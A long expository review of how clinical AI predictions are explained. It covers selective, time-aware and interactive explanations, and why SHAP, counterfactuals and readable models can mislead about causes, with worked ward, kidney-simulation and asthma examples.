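A complete explanation of a clinical prediction is often longer than its user can take in. For eCARTv5, the ward deterioration score, it would list 97 contributions, and the evidence for and against each of seven skin diagnoses is nearly as long. Three of the panel's desirable attributes address this problem. A selected explanation gives only some of the causes. A time-aware one is only as long as the user has time for. An interactive one can start short and let the user ask for more.

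### Which causes to keep

In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice proposed that cooperative speakers follow a few maxims in conversation, which *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies to the explanations that language models write. His maxim of quantity, to say as much as the conversation requires and no more, is a reason to show only some features, though it doesn't determine which ones. Clinicians seem to want the same, since 30 of the 39 in Brown and colleagues' comparison preferred to see only the top few features.

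Suppose a larger deterioration model than the three-feature one puts a patient's log-odds 3.5 above the ward average, and four facts account for the whole difference.

| Fact about the patient | Contribution to log-odds | Share of ward patients | Can staff change it today? | Does the nurse know it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In hospital for over ten days | 1.5 | 15% | no | yes |
| Heartbeat became irregular an hour ago | 0.9 | 5% | not easily | no |
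| On a high dose of a sedating painkiller | 0.7 | 10% | yes | yes |
| Very low sodium | 0.4 | 1% | only slowly | yes |

If the screen has room for one fact, a developer could choose it by at least four rules, and each picks a different one:

- the largest contribution: the long stay
- the most abnormal fact: the low sodium
- the most changeable fact: the painkiller
- the fact this nurse least expects: the irregular heartbeat

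Showing the largest contribution leaves out the least, because the long stay accounts for 43% of the difference and the sodium for only 11%. But the user may already know about the largest contribution. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, 2026) reports interviews with 14 intensive care doctors and nurses in Australia. A senior nurse pointed out that everyone knows a longer stay brings a higher risk of complications, so including it in an explanation adds little.

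Miller's review found that people often explain everyday events by picking out an abnormal cause. An unusual value is worth checking for its own sake, but it may hardly affect the prediction. A nurse who read only "very low sodium" would probably conclude that sodium was the main reason for the score, when it contributed the least of the four.

Brankovic and colleagues advise showing clinicians actionable variables, which here would include the painkiller. However, staff shouldn't change everything they can. The model can't distinguish between a drug that is making the patient worse by slowing their breathing and one that the patient needs for severe pain from whatever is making them worse.

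### What the user already believes

The fourth rule has some theoretical support. Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026) start from counterfactual explanations in *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, but argue that a definition must also account for how strongly the listener already believes each fact an explanation could offer. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl built a similar idea into a formal definition in 2005. As *Explanations of Mathematical Statements* describes it, their definition makes an explanation relative to a person's "epistemic state", roughly the set of causal models the person considers possible and a probability for each. The person knows a fact if its probability is 1.

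A crude score is enough to illustrate this (the formula is an invention, not Mahon and colleagues' definition):

value of mentioning a fact = contribution × (1 − user's probability that the fact is true)

The nurse already knows about the long stay, the painkiller and the sodium, so they score zero. The nurse gives an irregular heartbeat only the ward average probability of 5%, so it scores 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. For a doctor who knows only about the heartbeat, the heartbeat scores zero and the long stay scores 1.5 × 0.85, or about 1.3, ahead of the painkiller at 0.63 and the sodium at 0.40. The doctor should therefore hear first about the long stay, which would have been useless to the nurse.

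The two may also be asking different questions in the same words. According to *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025), people usually understand a "why?" question relative to a set of alternatives, which the asker's interests help determine. A nurse who asks why the patient is at high risk may mean "why now, when it was fine this morning?" If the other three facts were already true in the morning, the heartbeat is the right answer whatever the nurse believes. Much of the selection therefore depends on knowing the foil, the alternative the asker has in mind.

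In practice, software has no record of what a nurse believes, so a developer would probably program it to treat everything in the chart as known to staff. Suppose the chart shows a long stay only because nobody closed the record of an earlier admission, and the patient actually arrived yesterday. Correcting the entry would lower the model's predicted odds of deterioration more than fourfold. The nurse would spot the mistake immediately if the explanation included the length of stay, but the program leaves it out as something the nurse already knows.

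### What a short list can hide

Showing the largest contribution would have exposed that error, but it can hide others. For example, a model could have ten features that record which tests staff have ordered, each adding 0.2 to a patient's log-odds. Together they would add 2.0, making them the biggest influence on the score for the patient in the table. None would appear in a list of the top four contributions, so the explanation would look entirely medical even though the score would mostly reflect the staff's worries.

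Rahman's interviews included a real case in which a short list of factors left out an important one. The tool predicted alerts from a patient's early warning score up to eight hours ahead. For one patient, the researchers showed the top three factors from each of two explanation methods. The first method ranked the vital sign that triggered the alarm highest, but the second method's top three didn't include it. A clinician who sees only three factors can't tell whether the second method ranked that vital sign fourth or last.

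The clinicians mostly didn't mind such discrepancies as long as the alert itself was accurate. This is reasonable if they would examine the patient anyway. But the researchers had deliberately chosen cases in which the prediction was right, so the clinicians never needed the explanation to catch a wrong prediction.

Developers could reduce the risk with little effort by showing how much they have left out. "Long stay: 43% of the difference. Three other factors: 57%" is still short, and a user who reads it knows there is more to find. But this summary would not have exposed the ten small features unless the developer had also grouped them.

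### Time to read and data over time

The panel uses "time aware" to refer to the user's time. Researchers also use the phrase for explanations that show how a patient's data changed over time, a different property that can conflict with the one the panel meant.

For example, one model estimates whether an intensive care patient will soon need a breathing tube. Its developers displayed the SHAP scores over several hours as a force plot, a bar chart and a heatmap, and clinicians rated the heatmap the most useful. A heatmap of ten measurements over seven hours has 70 cells, while a bar chart of the latest hour alone has ten bars. The heatmap shows far more about the course of the illness, and someone used to heatmaps might take it in at a glance, but an opinion survey can't show whether a doctor could use it in ten seconds.

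Still, a trend can be worth the extra reading. A patient who breathes 24 times a minute may be getting worse if the rate was 16 four hours ago, and better if it was 30. Ten of the 14 clinicians in Rahman's interviews preferred actionable, timely data, such as physiological trends, to routine facts like length of stay.

### Decisions with thirty seconds left

In an emergency, even a short explanation can arrive too late. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested decision support for treating badly injured children. The 35 participants, nearly all physicians and surgeons, came from six US health systems. Each worked through 12 simulated cases based on real ones, deciding whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether they needed neurosurgery. Participants listened to a spoken report of each case for about 90 seconds, then had 30 seconds to finish.

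Participants had no support in three cases. In three others, a display collected the findings as the voice reported them, highlighted the abnormal ones and marked changes in vital signs. In the remaining six, the same display also gave risk predictions and recommendations after the report ended. The researchers simulated the system and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong, but told participants only that it could make mistakes. After excluding one person who had technical problems, they analyzed 816 decisions.

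The display was in effect a selected explanation. Developers chose its contents from the variables in two existing risk models, and physicians consulted on the design asked for abnormalities, changes over time and a clean layout. The display didn't show how much weight each finding had in a prediction, so the experiment is better evidence of what people can absorb under pressure than of how to explain a model.

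With both information and recommendations, the odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times those with no support (95% interval 1.21 to 2.70). With information alone, they were 1.26 times those with no support, but the interval (0.79 to 1.98) includes 1, which would mean no effect. The odds with both were 1.44 times those with information alone, which was also inconclusive (0.96 to 2.14), and neither kind of support slowed people down.

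The accuracy of the final answers, split by when participants gave them, complicates the result.

| Support | Accuracy of answers given during the report | Accuracy of answers given after the report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 55% |
| Information only | 55% | 65% |
| Information and recommendations | 64% | 68% |

The recommendations appeared only when the report ended, so they can't have shaped the answers in the middle column. Yet those answers were 9 points more accurate than the ones people gave with the information alone. Part of the gap arises because anyone who corrected a wrong answer after seeing a recommendation moved to the last column. But people made only 16 such corrections, so chance or easier cases may account for some of the recommendations' apparent benefit.

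Mastrianni and colleagues also detected no difference in accuracy between cases with right and wrong recommendations. They suggest that a recommendation can help by making people reconsider. One emergency physician said that advice that differed from their own plan was useful even when it was wrong, because it forced them to stop and think.

Participants answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared in 134 of the 408 decisions that came with one. About half of all first answers came after the ambulance crew's information and the first vital signs but before the physical examination findings. Participants changed only 11% of their first answers. An explanation that appears after the data are complete will therefore come too late for many of the decisions it is meant to inform, while an earlier one has to rely on less information.

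Mastrianni and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which laypeople had a similar difficulty. When people saw a wrong prediction before deciding, those with less time were less likely to adjust far enough away from it. When the advice came after they had made a decision, those with less time were less likely to change their minds. So for someone in a hurry, the order of the information may matter as much as its length.

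### Time-critical software under US rules

The time available also affects how US law treats decision support. Since 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act has excluded some of this software from the definition of a medical device. To be excluded, software must meet four criteria, the fourth of which is that a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the current guidance on these criteria, dates from January 29 and replaced a version issued on January 6.

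FDA previously addressed time-critical decisions under the third criterion. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, explains that the 2026 guidance moves this limit to the fourth. FDA now says that professionals may be unable to independently review the basis for a recommendation if the software is for time-critical decisions. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley written before the January 29 reissue, notes that FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine too readily, to the fourth criterion. The National Law Review found at least one passage that still applied the old limit under the third criterion, possibly by oversight.

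Moving the limit changes little in practice, as Covington points out, but the new reasoning is more relevant to explanations. If a clinician has no time to review the basis for a recommendation, a more detailed explanation can't solve the problem. The trauma experiment gives limited support to a developer who argues that a very short explanation makes review possible even in a hurry, since the information display alone did not clearly improve decisions.

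According to Covington, the guidance still doesn't define "time-critical". Severe blood loss in a child is clearly time-critical. A ward alarm that warns of deterioration several hours ahead is much harder to classify, because a nurse may have ten minutes to look into one alarm and ten seconds for the next.

### Explanations for people who use a tool every day

A clinician who sees the same kind of alert many times a week may need less explanation each time. Rahman concludes that explanations matter most when clinicians are deciding whether to trust a new tool, and less once they have seen it perform well. The interviewees also thought explanations would help junior staff and people facing complex cases more than experienced staff doing routine tasks. Seven of the 14 wanted explanations to be simple, concise and optional.

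This fits Combi and colleagues' view that daily users may want an explanation only when an output surprises them. However, these clinicians were predicting how their needs would change, and nobody followed them over time. Eleven of them had used decision support without AI, and the other three had never used a computerized tool.

Showing fewer explanations as users become familiar with a model also carries a risk. If a hospital changes how it records oxygen, a model that has been reliable for a year may start to make mistakes, and by then its regular users will be least inclined to look at the reasons for its outputs. Hiding an explanation until an output is surprising works only if the user can recognize a surprising output.

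A layered display can serve both kinds of user. *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (Jung, 2026) describes a prototype for a system that recommends ventilator settings. The first layer, beside the recommendation, shows how certain the system is and a warning if any input value is highly unusual. The second layer lists the available inputs, the importance of each feature and a simplified set of rules. Four resident physicians and four intensive care nurses tried the prototype in separate groups. Both groups liked the first layer. The physicians also found the second useful, but the nurses thought it was too detailed.

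Eight people looking at mockups can't establish what nurses in general want. But the first layer is well chosen, because it doesn't depend on the user thinking of the right question. A mistyped sodium value would trigger the warning even if it contributed little to the output, so users would see an error that a list of top features might hide. Future users had chosen these items from 17 kinds of explanation, including counterfactuals, which the prototype left out.

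### How a question becomes a calculation

An interactive explanation lets users ask for what they want to know, so the developer has less need to guess. The easiest way to build one is to give a general language model the patient's data and let it answer questions, but then nothing ensures that its answers reflect how the prediction model works.

*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) illustrates the problem with an imaginary clinic that uses a chatbot to help decide which patients to fast-track. A staff member asks what it would recommend if only the patient's troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, went from elevated to normal. The chatbot replies that it depends on the overall picture and that it would still lean toward fast-tracking. A linear model would give a definite answer, because a given change in one input always changes its total by the same amount.

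A language model may also accept a false premise. In an example from *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026), a user asks why a study-planning program didn't put a programming course in semester 3, although semester 3 would have been just as good. A language model answering without help wrongly cited a conflict with prerequisites, while a separate calculation correctly found none. Similarly, a nurse could ask why fast breathing set off the three-feature alarm when it hadn't, and a language model could easily make up a plausible medical reason.

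It is safer to let the language model interpret the question and leave the answer to other software. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, describe a system of this kind, the Explainability Assistant, attached to a model that predicts coronary artery disease from 13 features. It works in four steps:

1. The language model receives the question, part of the earlier conversation and a description of twenty functions, including what each is for and which inputs it needs.
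2. It returns the functions to run, with their inputs, and a sentence about what it is going to do. If the user asks what the model predicted for patient 42 and why, it names one function that retrieves the prediction and another that calculates that patient's SHAP scores.
3. The system's own server runs those functions on the prediction model.
4. A fixed template displays the results, which the language model never receives.

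This design prevents the language model from altering the numbers, and keeps patient records and explanation results away from the company that runs it. But the model also can't comment on a result or rephrase it for someone who is confused. The panel's definition of "interactive" includes understanding the user's needs and adapting to them, and this design sacrifices some of that for accuracy.

The language model can still make errors when it chooses a function. TalkToModel (Slack and colleagues, 2023) used a language model specially trained to translate questions into formal queries. According to Barbu and colleagues, it translated at most 76.8% correctly. They tested six newer models without such training on 343 conversational turns, and the models got between 72% and 90% entirely right. The two sets of questions differ, so these figures do not directly measure progress.

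Some worrying failures also don't show up in the averages. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the model in Barbu and colleagues' user study, got 87% of requests right overall but only two of the 15 that conflicted with the earlier conversation. It usually ran a function when it should have asked what the user meant. When the user had not specified a patient, two other models sometimes filled in patient 0 or 1 without saying so. A doctor could then get a faithful explanation of a prediction for the wrong patient. The system lists the functions it runs, so a user could notice the mistake, but a busy user may miss it.

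### Chat compared with a dashboard

Barbu and colleagues compared the assistant with a conventional dashboard of charts and sliders. Both used the same decision tree, which was right for 80% of the 60 test patients, and offered the same SHAP scores, counterfactuals and what-if calculations. Ten people took part, but the researchers excluded five whose answers showed signs of improper AI help or other misconduct, leaving five students and professionals from health fields.

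All five participants correctly retrieved a patient's prediction and the effect of changing one feature with either interface. The interfaces differed most when participants had to name the feature that contributed most to one patient's prediction. Four answered correctly with the chat, but with the dashboard all five named the feature that mattered most to the model overall, because the dashboard displayed both rankings side by side. Two of them said they found this unclear. Participants did better with the chat because it returned only that patient's ranking, which is a form of selection.

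Participants also rated the chat higher for ease of use, clarity and their own understanding, by a median of two points out of five, but no higher for trust or willingness to use it again. All three who gave follow-up interviews wanted a combination of the two interfaces. Five participants are too few to show which interface is better, and the study is mainly useful for showing the particular mistakes that people made.

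When asked to describe the prediction model, one participant named Gemini, the language model behind the chat, instead of the decision tree. The dashboard had no chatbot, so this mistake could not happen there. The mistake matters because either model can fail without the other. Someone who thinks Gemini made the prediction might trust it because Gemini writes well, or distrust it because chatbots make things up, but neither is a reason to trust or distrust a decision tree.

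Barbu and colleagues also cite concerns that fluent answers could increase over-reliance by hiding a model's limits. Their experiment couldn't test this because participants didn't have to decide whether to accept a prediction. In earlier research, people without machine-learning expertise generally preferred conversation to dashboards, but that preference would be a poor reason to adopt chat if its fluency made wrong predictions more convincing.

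### Why people asked for something they had not called essential

The participants in Kyrimi and colleagues' survey often asked for more interaction, although they had rated it as only desirable. These responses are partly consistent, because three quarters of the participants had scored interaction as important.

Participants also asked for less than the attribute requires. The panel defined it as a conversation that adapts to the user, but a button for more detail and a slider for what-if questions would satisfy much of what participants wanted. An expert could want both features and still doubt that every good explanation has to be a conversation.

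The setting probably also contributed to the requests for interaction. Participants were reading case studies in a questionnaire, with no patient waiting, and asking for an extra option had no downside for them. Kornowicz's experiment, which put evidence behind buttons, showed that people don't always use such an option when they have it. The requests are good evidence that a fixed explanation left questions unanswered, but weaker evidence that clinicians would ask those questions during a shift.

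### What a user can get by asking

Several other desirable attributes depend on the user and the context, and an interactive explanation can provide some of them when they are needed. A contrastive explanation requires a foil, which the user can supply by typing "why not heart failure?" For a counterfactual, the user can choose which input to change, so the system doesn't have to pick arbitrarily between lactate and oxygen. A user who suspects that a short list is incomplete can ask for the rest. A developer who offers these options doesn't have to decide in advance which attributes matter to which user.

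However, asking questions takes time, so interaction can't help much in a case like the trauma experiment, where many people decided before the system had finished its output. It also depends on users knowing what to ask. The nurse in the example of the misrecorded length of stay has no reason to ask about it, because the nurse believes the correct figure and nothing on the screen contradicts it. Follow-up questions are therefore a good supplement, but the initial explanation still has to include what users would not think to ask for, such as unusual inputs and the certainty of the prediction.

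Asking more questions can't produce information that the system doesn't have. A doctor who asks whether taking the patient off oxygen would help can learn only how the predicted risk would change, not whether the patient would benefit. Some language models in Barbu and colleagues' tests made a similar substitution when the user asked about treatment or prognosis, which none of the twenty functions covered. Instead of declining, they ran a series of explanation functions on the patient's record.

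## What a causal explanation is, and why common methods do not give one

The panel defines a causal explanation only with the phrase "Provide relevant causal information". It does not specify whether that information should be about what causes the model's output (model-causal) or what causes the illness (world-causal).

Information about what causes a model's output adds little to what "faithful" already requires. Most prediction models contain no information about cause and effect in the illness itself, and such information also falls outside Kyrimi and colleagues' final definition of an explanation, which covers only the model and its output.

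The two are easy to confuse because the same sentence can express either. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, a blog post from a British research hub on causality in healthcare AI, describes a hypothetical system that flags a patient as at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and lists low blood pressure first in its explanation. A doctor may conclude that sepsis has lowered the blood pressure and that treatment is urgent. That could well be right, but the explanation shows only that the model used blood pressure. It would be the same if a new heart drug had lowered the pressure.

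CHAI also describes a model that identifies a type of brain cancer from scans. A tool called ReX finds a part of a scan that is enough to produce the model's classification. In one scan, ReX highlighted the tumor. In another, which the model also classified correctly, ReX highlighted the eyeball. The eyeball caused the model's output but not the tumor. This result is valuable to an engineer because it reveals a fault in the model, but a surgeon can't learn anything about the disease from it.

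### Seeing a value and setting it

A hospital makes an observation when it looks at patients who are already on oxygen, and an intervention when it puts patients on oxygen. The intervention is written as do(oxygen) in Judea Pearl's notation for causal reasoning. Observing and intervening can lead to opposite conclusions about the same treatment.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 ward patients have a severe lung problem. Doctors give oxygen to most of them and to few of the others, and the oxygen halves the risk for those who need it.

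| Patients | Deteriorated with oxygen | Deteriorated without oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| 200 with a severe lung problem | 54 of 180 (30%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| 800 others | 1 of 20 (5%) | 39 of 780 (5%) |
| All 1,000 | 55 of 200 (27.5%) | 51 of 800 (6.4%) |

The bottom row is what an observer sees: patients on oxygen deteriorate more than four times as often as the rest. To find the effect of setting the oxygen, one has to keep the mix of patients the same and change only the treatment:

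P(deterioration | do(oxygen)) = sum over both groups of P(group) × P(deterioration | oxygen, group)

If everyone received oxygen, 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10% of patients would deteriorate. If nobody did, the figure would be 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 5% = 16%. So oxygen reduces the risk of deterioration, even though patients who get it deteriorate much more often than those who don't.

This calculation requires a record of who had the lung problem, and it works only if nothing else affects both the treatment and the outcome. A model trained on records that don't mention the lung problem can learn only from the bottom row, so it will add points for oxygen, as the three-feature deterioration model does.

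That model's counterfactual about oxygen, in which the predicted risk falls from 62% to 27%, comes from an intervention on an entry in the model's input, not on the patient's treatment. It is therefore no reason to take the oxygen away.

### How Shapley values fill in missing features

SHAP starts from the average prediction, with none of the patient's features revealed. It then reveals the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the output, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order, as in the earlier ward example. This average is the feature's Shapley value, a term from game theory for a player's share of a joint payoff.

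The model can't run with inputs missing, so the features that are still hidden need substitute values. In theory, Lundberg and Lee take these values from patients who share the features revealed so far, which is called conditioning. This is hard to calculate, so in practice they drew the values from all patients, an approximation that is exact only if the features are independent. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that drawing from all patients is in fact the right method.

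A clinical version of their main example has two inputs that always have the same value. Suppose a model outputs 1 if lactate is high and 0 if it isn't. Its second input, a red flag that the laboratory prints beside every high result, has no effect on the output. Half of the patients have high lactate, so the average output is 0.5. For a patient with high lactate, the output is 1, and the difference of 0.5 has to be divided between the two features.

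| Order of revealing | Conditioning | Intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate, then flag | lactate 0.5, flag 0 | lactate 0.5, flag 0 |
| Flag, then lactate | lactate 0, flag 0.5 | lactate 0.5, flag 0 |
| Average | lactate 0.25, flag 0.25 | lactate 0.5, flag 0 |

Under conditioning, a red flag implies high lactate, so revealing the flag alone raises the expected output to 1. The flag then gets half of the credit, even though the model never uses it. Under intervening, the program sets the flag to red but still draws the lactate from all patients, so the average output stays at 0.5 and the flag gets no credit.

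Janzing and colleagues justify this by distinguishing a patient's real features from the values that a program enters into the model. Entering a value breaks its links with the other features, whatever those links are in the world, so the only causal knowledge needed is that the model's inputs determine its output. The intervening version of SHAP therefore shows how the inputs causally affect the model's output. CHAI advises against any causal reading of SHAP, which is too strict for this version, provided the reader applies the result only to the model.

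Conditioning measures how much learning a feature's value changes the expected prediction. This may interest a doctor who wants to know which observation is most informative, but it doesn't measure a causal effect in either the model or the patient.

Janzing and colleagues also tested both versions on linear models and found that intervening came closer to the correct attributions. However, they took weight × (value − average) as correct, which is what intervening gives by design. The tests are therefore stronger evidence that the calculation works than that it answers the right question.

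Intervening also has a drawback, because it can run the model on unrealistic inputs. In the example, these include a red flag with a normal lactate, a combination no laboratory would report. This does no harm here because the model ignores the flag, but a complex model may give strange outputs for combinations that never occurred in its training data.

A bar chart of SHAP scores doesn't show which version of SHAP produced them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to reporting such scores, recommends that every paper state which version it used. It cites a catalog of at least four versions.

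### When one feature affects another

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, object that setting inputs one by one ignores what caused those inputs. In an invented example, a model adds 0.1 to the log-odds for every unit of blood pressure above average. It also takes smoking as an input but does not use it. Smoking raises blood pressure in this population, and smokers average 4 units above the overall mean. One smoker is 10 units above that mean, so the model's log-odds for this person are 1.0 higher than average.

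The intervening version attributes all of this to blood pressure. Heskes and colleagues instead fill in the hidden features with the values they would take in the world after the intervention. If smoking comes first, making the patient a smoker raises the expected blood pressure by 4 and the output by 0.4, which leaves 0.6 for blood pressure. If blood pressure comes first, it gets the full 1.0 and smoking gets 0. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.2 for smoking and 0.8 for blood pressure. Smoking's share is entirely an indirect effect through blood pressure.

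Conditioning would give the same numbers here, but it would also give them if smoking had no effect on blood pressure and a stressful job caused both. In that case, making someone smoke would not change their blood pressure, so the causal version would assign smoking zero.

Heskes and colleagues applied their method to bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. A day in October 2012 and one in December were both about 13 degrees, which is cool for October and warm for December, and the model predicted just over 6,000 rentals for each. The intervening version explained both predictions almost entirely by temperature. The causal version also credited the season, so its explanations for the two days differed. The result is sensible, but the researchers didn't test whether users understood the causal explanations better.

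Even so, these causal values do not fully describe cause and effect in the world. At one point, Heskes and colleagues describe each contribution as an estimate of a feature's total effect on the target (here, the patient's outcome), but their formula averages the model's output. The difference matters whenever the model has learned associations. For example, a ward patient has high lactate and is breathing normally only because they are on oxygen. The deterioration model puts their risk at 38%.

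| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What would the model output if the oxygen entry were "no" and nothing else changed? | 12% |
| What would it output after staff removed the oxygen and the patient started to breathe fast? | 27% |
| How likely would the patient then be to deteriorate? | Probably more likely than before, but the model can't provide a figure |

Ordinary SHAP, in its interventional version, addresses the first question, and causal SHAP addresses the second. A doctor wants the answer to the third. Both of the model's outputs are below 38%, so either could make removing the oxygen look like a good idea.

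The causal version also needs information that SHAP does not. A developer must put the features in at least a rough causal order. For features at the same level, the developer must also decide whether they share a hidden cause or affect each other, as obesity and sleep apnea do. *Causal SHAP* (2025) tries to infer the structure from the data with an established algorithm. In its standard form, that algorithm assumes that no important common cause is missing from the data, but the lung problem in the oxygen example is a common cause that was not recorded. Carriero and colleagues point out that a complete diagram of causes is rarely available for a clinical prediction model with many variables.

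### An accurate model with misleading explanations

The kidney disease simulation by Carriero and colleagues shows these problems clearly because they specified the causes in it. The model predicted kidney disease well (AUROC 0.80) from smoking, high blood pressure, age and an insulin prescription, but its SHAP values were a poor guide to the causal role of three of these four features.

| Feature | Effect on kidney disease in the simulation | Role according to SHAP | Reason for the difference |
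|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Raises the risk by raising blood pressure | Least important feature | The model already has blood pressure |
| Age | Raises the risk | Lowers the prediction | The data cover only hospital patients |
| Insulin | None | Most important feature | It is a sign of diabetes, which the data leave out |

Once the model has a patient's blood pressure, knowing whether the patient smokes adds little to the prediction. A patient who saw smoking ranked as the least important factor might conclude that quitting would be pointless, even though smoking led to the high blood pressure. The causal version of Shapley values could correct this by giving smoking part of the credit for the high blood pressure.

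The reversal for age arises because the data include only hospital patients. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 younger people and 10% of 1,000 older people have kidney disease. Among the younger people, half of those with the disease are in hospital, but only 2% of those without it. Among the older people, the figures are 60% and 20%, because older people are more often in hospital for other reasons. The hospital then has 25 younger patients with the disease and 19 without, so 57% of its younger patients have it. It has 60 older patients with the disease and 180 without, so 25% of its older patients have it. Older people are twice as likely as younger people to have the disease in the population, but less than half as likely among hospital patients.

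Statisticians call a variable like hospitalization a collider, because arrows from two causes meet there in a causal diagram. Selecting people by a collider can create an association between its causes or reverse an existing one. Attributing the model's output to the features in different proportions wouldn't help, because the output does fall with age.

The problem with insulin has a different fix, which is to include diabetes in the data. Carriero and colleagues expect that insulin would then probably stop being an important predictor. Its apparent importance thus depends on what else the hospital recorded, although its effect on the kidneys is zero either way. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, similarly warns that a high SHAP value may point to an unmeasured proxy instead of a direct cause.

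The simulation shows that a model can pass the usual tests of prediction while its explanation is wrong about causes in several ways. No simple rule, such as distrusting the top feature, would correct all of these errors. The simulation can't show how often real models have these problems, because it was designed to contain all of them.

It also weakens an argument that Kyrimi and colleagues repeat, that explainable AI can help guarantee a "truthful causality" in the model's reasoning. Clinicians who checked this model against medical knowledge might reject it because its association between age and the outcome is the opposite of what they would expect. Yet Carriero and colleagues note that the pattern is real among hospital patients and could be worth keeping in a model for similar hospitals.

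Some clinical researchers now caution against reading a model's explanations as causal. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, which predicts live births after fertility treatment, warns that a high SHAP score for embryo quality or the woman's age doesn't mean that changing it would change the chance of a birth. The same study recommends using the explanations to counsel patients. The warning may not help a patient who wants to know what to do differently unless the clinician repeats it.

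### A useful feature that is unrelated to the outcome

Insulin and oxygen are associated with the outcomes that the models predict. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes features that help a model predict an outcome without being associated with it, which statisticians call suppressors. Suppose a disease raises blood pressure and is equally common at every age. Blood pressure also rises with age, so a reading of 150 is stronger evidence of the disease in a 30-year-old than in an 80-year-old. A good model will correct for this by subtracting an amount that increases with age. Age then has a negative weight, although older people are no less likely to have the disease.

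Haufe and colleagues also give a version with exact weights. Let y be +1 for patients with the disease and −1 for those without it, with equal probability. The two features are

x₁ = y + noise₁

x₂ = noise₂

The noise terms are normally distributed with variances of 0.8 and 0.5. Take the correlation between them to be 0.5. The second feature alone contains no information about the disease, but it does contain information about the noise in the first. For a given x₂, the expected noise in x₁ is

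correlation × (standard deviation of noise₁ / standard deviation of noise₂) × x₂ = 0.5 × √(0.8/0.5) × x₂ ≈ 0.63x₂

The best linear model subtracts this amount, which gives x₁ − 0.63x₂. Rescaling the weights so that their squares add up to 1 doesn't change any classification:

score = 0.85x₁ − 0.53x₂

The model predicts disease if the score is above zero. The subtraction reduces the variance of the noise from 0.8 to 0.6 and raises accuracy from about 87% to 90%, so the weight on x₂ is not a mistake, and deleting the feature would make the model worse.

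But explanations of this model can easily mislead. Both features average zero, so the SHAP score of each is its weight times its value. For a patient with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = −1, the first feature gets 0.42 and the second gets 0.53. The second feature is therefore ranked as the top reason for predicting the disease, even though it is unrelated to the disease.

A counterfactual has the same problem. If x₂ had been 1 instead of −1, the score would have been negative and the model would have predicted no disease. This is true of the model, but changing x₂ would not affect whether the patient is ill. With blood pressure and age as the features, it would amount to telling patients that they would have had a healthy result if they had been older.

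Changing an input can even affect the model's output when changing the real feature would not. Suppose a blood pressure cuff reads too low, and a technician records the size of the error. A model can recover the true pressure by adding the recorded error to the reading. If the cuff's error grows, the reading falls by the same amount and the output doesn't change. But SHAP may enter a larger error without lowering the reading, and then the output rises. SHAP therefore gives the error a score, even though the cuff's inaccuracy doesn't affect the model's output.

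Haufe and colleagues propose that, at a minimum, any feature a method marks as important must be statistically associated with the outcome. They call this requirement the statistical association property. Summarizing earlier work, they report that LIME, counterfactual explanations, and both the conditioning and intervening versions of SHAP do not guarantee it.

These methods are meant only to describe the model, and x₂ does matter to the model, so the scores themselves are defensible. But this doesn't justify the way people use them. A high score for a patient's sex, for example, might mean that a model relies on sex to predict the outcome, or that it is adjusting the result of a blood test whose normal range differs between men and women. An auditor would respond very differently to these two cases, and the score doesn't distinguish between them.

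Tests of faithfulness don't solve this problem. A common test is to remove a feature and check whether the model's accuracy drops. Here, removing x₂ and retraining the model lowers accuracy from 90% to 87%, so an explanation that ranks x₂ highly would pass. Faithfulness to the model is an essential attribute, but it isn't evidence that an explanation is informative about the disease.

Haufe and colleagues point to methods that correctly give x₂ no importance by relating each feature to the outcome separately. These methods exclude suppressors, but their explanations still aren't causal. In the kidney simulation, such a method would still assign importance to insulin, because patients who take insulin have more kidney disease. *cc-Shapley* (2026) builds causal knowledge into the Shapley calculation, on the grounds that the scores are ambiguous without it.

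### Readable models and the asthma rule

The suppressor model has two weights that anyone can read, but the same weights would have a different meaning if the features were independent. Haufe and colleagues therefore reject the idea that simple models are free of the problem. Epidemiologists have long known a related mistake, reading every coefficient in a regression table as a causal effect. They call it the Table 2 fallacy, after the place in a paper where regression results often appear. As Carriero and colleagues explain, the assumptions needed for a causal reading usually hold for at most one variable, such as the treatment under study. In the oxygen example, recording the lung problem would make it possible to estimate the effect of oxygen, but the weights for lactate and breathing still wouldn't be causal effects.

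The best-known clinical case comes from a large American project in the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that one program learned a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If doctors had used the rule to decide whom to send home, they would have denied asthma patients the intensive care that lowered their risk.

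The project had also trained neural networks, which were the most accurate models. On one dataset, their AUROC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use on patients. They assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, which they could have corrected, but they could not see what else might need correcting. The logistic regression model also predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, but the researchers could find the weight for asthma and change it.

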